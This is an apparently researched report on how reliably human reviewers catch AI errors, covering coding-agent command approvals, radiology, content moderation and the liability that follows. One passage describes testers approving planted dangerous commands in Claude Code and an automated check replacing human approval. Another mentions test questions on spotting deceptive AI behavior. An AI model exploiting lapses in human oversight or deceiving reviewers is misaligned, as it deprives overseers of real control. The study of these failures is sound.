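A reviewer can let an error through because she doesn't notice anything wrong, or because she has a doubt and approves the output anyway. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates the two. Suppose that every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that wrong outputs on average make her more suspicious than right ones. Her sensitivity is the distance between those two averages. Her threshold is how suspicious she must be before she objects. The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′:

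d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, quick to object | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Rested, slow to object | 50% | 2% | 2.1 |
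| Exhausted | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |

The second and third reviewers have the same catch rate, but for different reasons. The second could catch 80% of errors by objecting more readily, but would then reject 10% of good outputs. The third, who is exhausted, would have to reject about one in three good outputs to catch as many errors. A claimant usually has only one missed error to show the court, and the court can't tell from it which kind of reviewer missed it.

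A lax threshold is easier to call negligent, because the reviewer had a doubt and could have acted on it. The Hand test gives a figure for the threshold. In the earlier example, a wrong rejection costs $500 and a missed error costs $50,000, so the reviewer should reject any output that she thinks has more than about a 1% chance of being wrong, assuming she can't check it further. If she rejects only the outputs she thinks are probably wrong, her threshold is far too lax.

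People don't fully choose their threshold for reporting an error. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that the rarity of targets had raised people's thresholds without changing their sensitivity, and several attempts to get them to lower the threshold failed. The design of the task can also move the threshold. When Beck and colleagues required some workers to type in the correct figure for each answer they rejected, those workers rejected fewer answers, both right and wrong. A deployer that requires extra work for every objection is partly responsible when reviewers don't object.

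Poor sensitivity is the more likely explanation for the results of a more recent experiment. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and an AI could do better together than either could alone. Their 1,886 questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and spotting deceptive behavior by an AI assistant. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's. About 420 online fact-checkers also answered the questions without seeing the AI's answers.

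The AI got 69% of the questions right and the fact-checkers' majority vote got 50%, excluding one set of questions that were too easy for the AI. The fact-checkers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect system for choosing between them could therefore have raised accuracy above the AI's by at most about nine percentage points. The best system that Xu and colleagues tried raised it by 0.4 points, which could easily have been chance.

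The researchers then picked the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed 46 new participants its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, participants' accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's own. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had got right, where accuracy rose from 44% to 61%. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19% to 25%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

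The 61% figure is slightly less bad than it looks. About a fifth of the participants who adopted a suggestion in those cases still gave the correct answer, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was right, so they adopted a wrong answer in about 48% of cases. Participants who saw the suggestions were also no less accurate on these questions than people working alone.

If each refusal to adopt a suggestion counts as an objection, the participants objected to 39% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they could tell wrong answers from right ones, of only about 0.5. At that sensitivity, they would have had to reject about 65% of the right answers to catch 80% of the wrong ones, so telling them to be stricter would have achieved little. But they were laypeople answering very hard questions, and a specialist reviewing work in her own field should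 do better.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, provide some of the clearest evidence of what happens when people approve one item after another. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, traditionally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

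A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests. Users also rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't approve everything, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another.

A test with planted errors is more informative. Anthropic hired a research vendor to run coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

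The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Some of the decline over the session may be due to differences between testers, if those who approved without reading also got through more requests. But even 17% is a very low catch rate for commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, and most of the testers probably hadn't read them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which will help only if they do it much more carefully than these testers did.

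### Does accountability help?

One of the main arguments for holding people liable is that the prospect of paying damages makes them more careful. Psychologists have tested a milder form of this pressure by telling people they will have to answer for their performance, and the results have been mixed.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found less automation bias among students who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students did a simulated combat task with an automated aid that helped them identify targets. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more mistakes than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but holding students accountable eliminated the difference.

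Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots used to computerised cockpits through simulated flights. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whether or not the experiment had made them accountable. This may be only because conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. Working pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little.

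Telling people that they are responsible also seems to do little. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked participants to shortlist job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Participants checked more when warned that the system could make errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

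Financial incentives have had mixed effects. Beck and colleagues promised half of their workers a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and hard to win, and the workers may already have been doing their best. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people solving mazes with a simulated AI relied on it less blindly when they stood to earn more (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). Anyone who puts in the effort can check a route through a maze, but extra effort doesn't help much if a reviewer doesn't understand what makes an answer wrong.

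None of these experimenters threatened anyone with a lawsuit, which would be far more serious than an awkward interview or a lost bonus. But a lawsuit is also unlikely and comes long after the decision, and an employer or insurer will often pay the damages. In a 2019 thesis at Arizona State University, Wilkins writes that much of the research on accountability is about how people deal with other people, and doubts that it applies to modern automated systems.

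On this evidence, liability probably does the most good when the relevant facts are in front of the reviewer and she only has to look at them, as in the naproxen case. It seems less likely to help someone who has been watching for a rare failure for an hour, because she can't stop her attention from fading by willpower alone. Liability for missed errors also gives reviewers a reason to lower their thresholds and reject more good outputs, which courts seldom take into account.

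### Other remedies

Skitka's report to NASA describes a second experiment, which tested several remedies on 144 students. Students made no fewer errors when they worked in pairs, when they saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, or when they were told that they must, rather than could, verify every instruction. Explaining automation bias and how to avoid it reduced errors of commission from 3.8 out of six with ordinary training to 2.6, but had no effect on errors of omission. These results give deployers reason to doubt that adding a reminder or a second signature after a mistake will prevent others.

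AI developers often suggest that a system should explain its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. In Vasconcelos's maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a wrong answer much easier to spot. An explanation that listed the patient's other medicines and highlighted the blood thinner would help the physician in the naproxen case. A fluent paragraph about why naproxen suits most patients might make the physician more likely to accept the wrong recommendation.

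Another approach is to have people reach their own view before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think first, such as delaying the AI's answer. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people the AI's answer and an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least. Judging every case first also takes most of the time the AI was meant to save, so deployers will be reluctant to require it for routine work.

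Choosing reviewers who are more sceptical of AI might help too. In Beck's experiment, the more sceptical workers caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more good answers.

Planted errors have worked better than reminders. In Wolfe's 2007 experiments, the only thing that worked was interrupting the search with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people were told immediately whether they were right. They then kept a better threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they spotted them.

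Planted errors also let a deployer measure its reviewers' catch rate, which is much easier than confirming that an AI rarely errs. If a deployer plants 200 errors and its reviewers catch 120, their catch rate for errors of that kind is about 60%, give or take seven percentage points. The deployer then knows that they are likely to miss about 40% of real errors of that kind, and would find it hard to argue later that it had expected them to catch nearly everything.

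## How reliably do radiologists catch an AI's mistakes?

Researchers have also tested radiologists with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They rated each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

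| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as very experienced ones. Experience helped a good deal when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then got fewer than half of the ratings right. The inexperienced ones were especially likely to follow a suggestion to rate a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

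These figures are not estimates of how often radiologists miss an AI's errors at work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's health depended on the answers. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a real system's. A radiologist would probably soon stop trusting a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

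The radiologists also never read the mammograms without a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. The 60-point drop among the beginners therefore reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. A wrong rating isn't always an uncaught error either, because a radiologist could reject the suggested rating and choose a different wrong one. The experiment does show that wrong advice sways radiologists at every level of experience.

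Doctors did about as badly in another experiment, described by RSNA, a professional society for radiologists. Radiologists and other physicians got advice from an AI, along with one of two kinds of explanation. When the explanation pointed to part of the image, they were right 92.8% of the time if the advice was correct and 23.6% of the time if it was incorrect. With the other kind of explanation, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%.

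### Tests of commercial products

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same ones with a commercial AI's marks, which showed suspicious areas and a score for each. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was wrong on nearly half of them. It missed 14 cancers and marked something suspicious on 14 normal mammograms.

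Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% (about ten) without the AI and 39% (between five and six) with it. This is the most direct evidence that an AI's failure to flag cancers can make experienced radiologists overlook ones they would otherwise have found.

The readers' eye movements only partly explain the missed cancers. On these cases, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to account for the misses, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

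The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the falsely marked mammograms when they worked alone, and 39% when they could see the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it when they worked alone, and two did with the AI's help. The low scores may have reassured them.

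False alarms misled the least experienced radiologists in an experiment by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, with and without a commercial AI. The AI gave at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the falsely marked spot had no aneurysm. With it, they were certain in only seven, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of nine. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

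Yet the beginners also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The AI found every aneurysm in this test, so the experiment can't show what the radiologists would have done if it had missed one. Many of them assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they weren't very worried about what it might overlook.

A false alarm gives a radiologist a particular place to check, and an expert can often see that the mark is on a harmless loop of artery. When the AI misses something, she has to search the whole image without a mark to guide her. In the previous section's terms, accepting a false alarm is an error of commission, and overlooking a problem the AI missed is an error of omission. The results for experienced readers suggest that errors of omission are harder to avoid.

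Two of the radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A patient would then have an unnecessary scan to protect the radiologist from legal liability. Mock-jury studies partly support the radiologists' worry.

### Deciding which errors the AI caused

Researchers in Beijing ran a larger experiment with an AI that detects tears of a knee ligament on MRI scans. The 40 participants were sports medicine and orthopaedic doctors, not radiologists. Each diagnosed 200 knees twice, once with the AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. Half of the doctors used the AI first. The AI raised the doctors' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

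The researchers attributed 132 of the 290 errors that doctors still made with the AI (45.5%) to automation bias. They counted an error as automation bias if the AI was wrong and the doctor, who had diagnosed the same knee correctly alone, got it wrong with the AI. In 833 other cases, a correct AI diagnosis led a doctor who had been wrong alone to the right answer.

The same comparison gives the doctors' accuracy separately for the knees that the AI got right and wrong:

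| | Share of readings | Doctors right without AI | Doctors right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| AI was wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |

So the doctors caught about two thirds of the AI's errors, which is much better than in the mammography experiments, but still worse than they did on the same knees without it. The bottom row hardly affects the overall result because the AI was seldom wrong:

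overall accuracy = (1 − AI error rate) × accuracy when the AI is right + AI error rate × accuracy when it is wrong

An AI can make doctors better overall while making them worse at catching its mistakes, because an eleven-point gain on 91% of the readings far outweighs a ten-point loss on the other 9%. The patients who sue will mostly come from that 9%. A jury will see a doctor who followed a wrong diagnosis, but not the many patients helped by the same habit of trusting the AI.

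The 45.5% figure depends on the counting rule. Doctors don't always give the same answer when they see a scan again, so some of the 132 errors might have happened without the AI. But the rule leaves out cases in which a doctor was wrong both times and the AI was wrong too, although a better AI might have corrected the doctor. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. A rule like that could raise the share in the knee experiment to about 80%.

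Neither rule would help much in a lawsuit, because there is normally only one reading, made with the AI on the screen. The doctor's own account may not help either. The researchers interviewed 20 of the participants, and all denied that the AI had misled them, including one who said its mistakes were obvious.

The AI showed its confidence in each diagnosis, and the researchers had also warned the doctors not to rely on it when that confidence was low. The doctors were still misled more often than helped when its confidence was only 25%. The researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest scans would have prevented 55 of the 132 errors and lost only 27 of the 833 corrections.

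### Results from screening programmes

In real screening, radiologists working with AI have done well. The strongest evidence is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to usual screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), the AI in the AI-supported arm scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists looked at each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them.

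In the trial, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. They could find more cancers overall and still miss some they would have caught without AI, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

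The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) ruled out a substantial increase. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both arms.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane compares Taib's experiment with another study from July 2026, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to specialists' detection rates. Pesapane attributes the opposite results to differences in who read alongside the AI. The choice of cases probably explains more. Taib's 39% covers only cancers that the AI missed, while MASAI's 80.5% covers all cancers. MASAI could have had the same results even if its radiologists had caught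 very few of the AI's errors.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring that catch rate in practice. The study followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI. The AI labelled more than half of the mammograms "normal" and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared one the AI had rated highly suspicious. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI and 5.7 when neither did.

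The AI produced its labels for every woman, including those whose radiologists didn't see them. That makes it possible to compare how many cancers radiologists found among the mammograms it had called normal:

| | Radiologists using the AI | Radiologists not using it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms labelled normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for discussion with colleagues | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
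| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists using the AI found a little over half as many cancers per mammogram, which is close to the drop from 71% to 39% in Taib's experiment. But the numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The radiologists decided when to use the AI, and seem to have used it more for easier mammograms. They questioned mammograms labeled "normal" about as often as colleagues who read the same mammograms without seeing the label, so they weren't simply approving everything.

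Even if automation bias caused the whole difference, it would be small compared with the benefit. If the radiologists with AI had found cancers at the same rate as those without it, they would have found about 36 among the "normal" mammograms instead of 20, so the label caused them to miss at most about 16. The alerts led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers in women whom a radiologist had at first cleared, although the second radiologist might have found some of those anyway. Radiologists also rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts they saw.

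The German figures also show that an AI's misses are rare in ordinary work. Radiologists working without the AI found a cancer in about one of every 4,300 mammograms that it had labelled normal (0.023%). This figure leaves out cancers that both the radiologists and the AI missed. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* reports a similar result from Norway, where the 70% of mammograms with the lowest AI scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. Errors this rare may be even harder to catch than those in the experiments, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

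How much care is reasonable for a mammogram that the AI has called normal depends partly on the cost of finding a cancer the AI missed. In Germany, radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these mammograms. If two radiologists read every one, they spent about 168 hours for each of the 20 cancers they found. They also recalled 1,905 women for further tests, which means about 94 false alarms for each cancer found. At invented prices of $200 for an hour of a radiologist's time and $500 for a false alarm, finding each cancer would cost about $81,000.

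That may well be worth it, depending on how much the patient gains from an earlier diagnosis. But Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the "normal" mammograms, radiologists using the AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than those without it, compared with 17.6% when they did read them.

### What radiologists miss without AI

The law compares a radiologist with competent colleagues, who miss a fair amount when working without AI. Conti and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 3% to 6% for radiologists' diagnoses and 31% to 37% for cross-sectional imaging such as CT. The estimates differ partly because researchers counted different things as errors and studied groups with different proportions of healthy patients, so neither range is much use to a court that doesn't know how the researchers arrived at it.

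Breast screening gives a clearer baseline because programmes follow women up. In MASAI's standard arm, two radiologists reading every mammogram missed about 26% of the cancers diagnosed at screening or before the next screening. A single reader does much worse when measured over a longer period. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that, over 39 months of follow-up in England, the first radiologist to read the mammogram had flagged 43.7% of the cancers, compared with 54.1% for Google's AI.

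Many interval cancers were too small to see, or hadn't yet developed, when the woman was screened. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%). *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers that followed three-dimensional mammography. Reviewers classed 17% as missed and another 22% as having slight but significant signs, and saw no signs in 41%.

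If the Swiss share also applied in Sweden, two radiologists working normally would overlook visible signs in about 8% of all cancers. Even that probably overstates carelessness, because the reviewers knew that these women had developed cancer, and a faint shadow is much easier to see when you know there is something to find.

The most relevant baseline for a radiologist who reviews an AI's output is how often her colleagues would catch the AI's errors, which may be harder than average to catch. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that the AI had marked the right place in only three of 18 cancers that radiologists had missed in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. If radiologists and AI tend to miss the same cancers, a radiologist's review adds less protection than their separate error rates would suggest,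 and a colleague is less likely to have caught the cancer she missed.

Taib's readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers when they worked alone, so a person can see at least some of these cancers. A patient could use that figure to argue that a careful radiologist should have found the cancer. The radiologist could reply that the readers found only 39% when they used the AI, as she did. Which figure is the fair comparison depends partly on whether she could have read the image before looking at the AI's marks, as the radiologists in MASAI did.

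Radiologists' performance without AI could also decline over time. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies. They found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, and other changes may have contributed to the drop. But if radiologists lose skill in the same way, "what a competent colleague would have seen" will become an easier standard to meet.

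### Speed and long hours

*Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) reports that radiologists' workloads have grown dramatically over the past two decades and cites several studies in favour of limiting workloads to reduce errors. In a small experiment described in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015), five radiologists read abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and then at about twice that pace. They made major misses in six of 60 scans at the normal pace and 16 of 60 at the faster one.

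Long days seem to have a smaller effect. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues (2010) tested 40 radiologists and trainees on X-rays of possible fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Tarek Hanna and colleagues (2018) looked at 2.9 million real examinations and linked serious errors to longer and busier shifts.

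*Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), by Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, analysed how 360 screening readers read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. As the readers worked through a batch, they got faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the share of cancers they found did not change significantly. Attention therefore does not always fade in the way Mackworth saw with his pointer. A mammogram's place near the end of a batch would be a weak excuse for missing a cancer, unless the radiologist had also been working unusually long hours or at an unusual speed.

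AI could relieve some of the pressure on radiologists, but it won't necessarily do so. The MASAI trial reduced the number of readings mainly by having one radiologist, instead of two, read most women's mammograms. Parikh and Lexa report that researchers found no significant overall time savings from AI across comparable studies of medical imaging.

When radiologists read faster with AI, they aren't necessarily being careless. In the German study, they spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms the AI had labelled normal and 30 seconds on those it had left unlabelled. Many of the "normal" ones were presumably easier, and a sensible radiologist would spend less time on them anyway. To use the 16 seconds as evidence of carelessness, a patient would need to show how long radiologists spend on the same mammograms when they can't see the label, and the researchers had no way to record that.

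## How reliably do content moderators correct automated decisions?

It is difficult to say how many of an AI's errors content moderators catch, and sometimes whether the AI made an error at all. A biopsy or a later scan can usually show whether a radiologist was right, but there is seldom such a clear way to check a moderator's decision about whether a post may stay on a social media platform.

### From flag to appeal

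Platforms run posts through classifiers, AI systems that estimate how likely each post is to break a rule. When the estimate is high enough, the platform removes the post automatically. Less certain cases go into a queue, along with posts users have reported. A moderator then removes each post, leaves it up or passes it to a specialist. Anyone who disagrees with the result can appeal to the platform and then, in the European Union, to an independent dispute body.

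The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict a post or an account. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million statements from eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Social Media Today also reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 to about 5,900 during 2026.

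No moderator reviewed most of TikTok's removals, so no moderator could have been careless in making them. Moderators mostly work as escalation reviewers, so they see a post that the classifier missed only if a user reports it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company will move the easier decisions to newer language models and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult ones. Its moderators may then make errors at a higher rate even if they are as careful as before.

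The platforms' figures tell us more about how long a post waits for review than about how long a moderator looks at it. TikTok reviews 88.7% of user-flagged content within 24 hours, according to Social Media Today. For the time per decision, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) relies on a 2020 report by Paul Barrett, which put the pace at 600 to 800 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is 36 to 48 seconds each. The German radiologists spent less than that on a typical mammogram, but a moderator may have to watch a video or work out whether a threat is a joke.

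### When is a decision wrong?

In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician called in parliament for the "sacrifice" and "hanging" of public officials, including himself. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where people shared it about 20,000 times. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) reports that Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One moderator decided that it broke the rules, but another disagreed. Meta's own specialists agreed with the second moderator. So did the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, after consulting experts.

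The final ruling implies that one moderator caught the classifier's error and the other missed it. But the speech did call for hangings, and deciding whether it was incitement required some knowledge of Pakistani politics. It would be harsh to call a moderator negligent for misjudging in under a minute a question on which the Board consulted experts.

Moderators often disagree about the same comment. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) found only two studies that had directly measured how often this happens, both with volunteers on the discussion site Reddit. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in one study and 13% in the other. The moderators' judgments also differed from what had actually happened to the comments 26% to 28% of the time.

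These figures give a rough idea of how often a competent moderator would look wrong. Suppose each moderator independently departs from the team's usual view in a share e of cases. Two of them will then disagree when exactly one departs from it:

disagreement rate = 2 × e × (1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 23% implies that each moderator departs from the usual view about 13% of the time, and a rate of 13% implies about 7%. In practice, the departures will cluster on borderline posts. This matters for negligence because a moderator who sides with a sizeable minority of competent colleagues has probably taken reasonable care, while one who disagrees with nearly all of them may have had a lapse.

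Paid moderators with detailed manuals may agree more often than volunteers do, but training and written definitions don't eliminate disagreement. Tonneau and colleagues gave trained native speakers a definition of hate speech based on Twitter's policy. When these speakers sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral, their agreement was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

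A platform can also change what counts as an error by retraining its reviewers. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples.

Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a system that predicts which posts a team of moderators will disagree about and recommends them for a majority vote. In a simulation on a large public dataset, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions about as consistent as sending all of them. In a smaller test, in which online workers applied a real Reddit rule, reaching that point took 60% of cases. A vote would give a court a record of what a moderator's colleagues thought before anyone knew the consequences, though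 it doesn't prove that a decision is right.

### Wrong advice about illegal posts

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when an AI gives them wrong advice about illegal content. Their subjects were 450 ordinary internet users in Germany, not professional moderators. Each user had to report the illegal posts in a simulated feed of 12 and pick the legal provision each one broke. Two of the posts broke German criminal law, for example by inciting hatred or selling drugs.

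A third of the users worked without AI. Another third saw one provision that the AI recommended, with a short reason. The rest saw the AI's arguments for and against several provisions, but no recommendation. In both groups with AI, it was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. In the last group, it erred by giving stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

| What the AI showed | Users correct when the AI was right | Users correct when it was wrong | Median time when it was right |
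|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

Showing evidence instead of a single recommendation raised accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong. It helped most when the AI chose a nearly correct provision, such as one on incitement to crime instead of hate speech. Users who saw a single recommendation were much better at rejecting completely irrelevant provisions than nearly correct ones, so there was less room for improvement in those cases.

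The small loss of accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance. If it is real, the better design depends on the AI's error rate. At an error rate of 5%, overall accuracy is 84.7% with a single recommendation and 81.6% with arguments. At 30%, it is 74.5% with a single recommendation and 79.6% with arguments. The two designs are equally accurate at an error rate of about 14%, so a platform with a very accurate AI could reasonably choose the single recommendation, even though it leaves people worse at catching the AI's errors.

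The posts in the experiment were illegal, and the AI was wrong only about which law they broke, so the experiment can't show how readily people reject a false flag on a harmless post. Choosing the right law also didn't make users more lenient. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of those who saw arguments still chose a severe step such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one recommendation. This difference could be due to chance.

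The users also had far more time than moderators get. Reading the arguments added about 32 seconds to the median decision, which is most of the time a moderator has for an entire post at Barrett's pace. If a platform adopted this design without lowering its targets, moderators would probably stop reading the arguments.

### Posts that no moderator reviews

Tonneau and colleagues examined the opposite error, harmful posts that stay up. For their study, native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, sampled from all public tweets posted during a 24-hour period in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Users may have deleted some of the others themselves, since hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than harmless ones. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear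 than other hateful tweets.

The researchers then asked whether more moderators could have solved the problem. None of the classifiers they tested could reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones. But the best classifiers ranked tweets fairly well, with about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%, so moderators could work down the list from the top. The researchers simulated this process, prioritizing tweets that were already attracting likes, replies and shares.

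| Moderators who read each tweet | Moderators needed to prevent 80% of exposure to hate | Cost as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Three | 21,665 | 7.9% |

Both rows assume a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour. If three moderators read each tweet, the staff Twitter reported in 2023 would have prevented an average of only about 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with staffing figures. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have gone almost entirely unmoderated.

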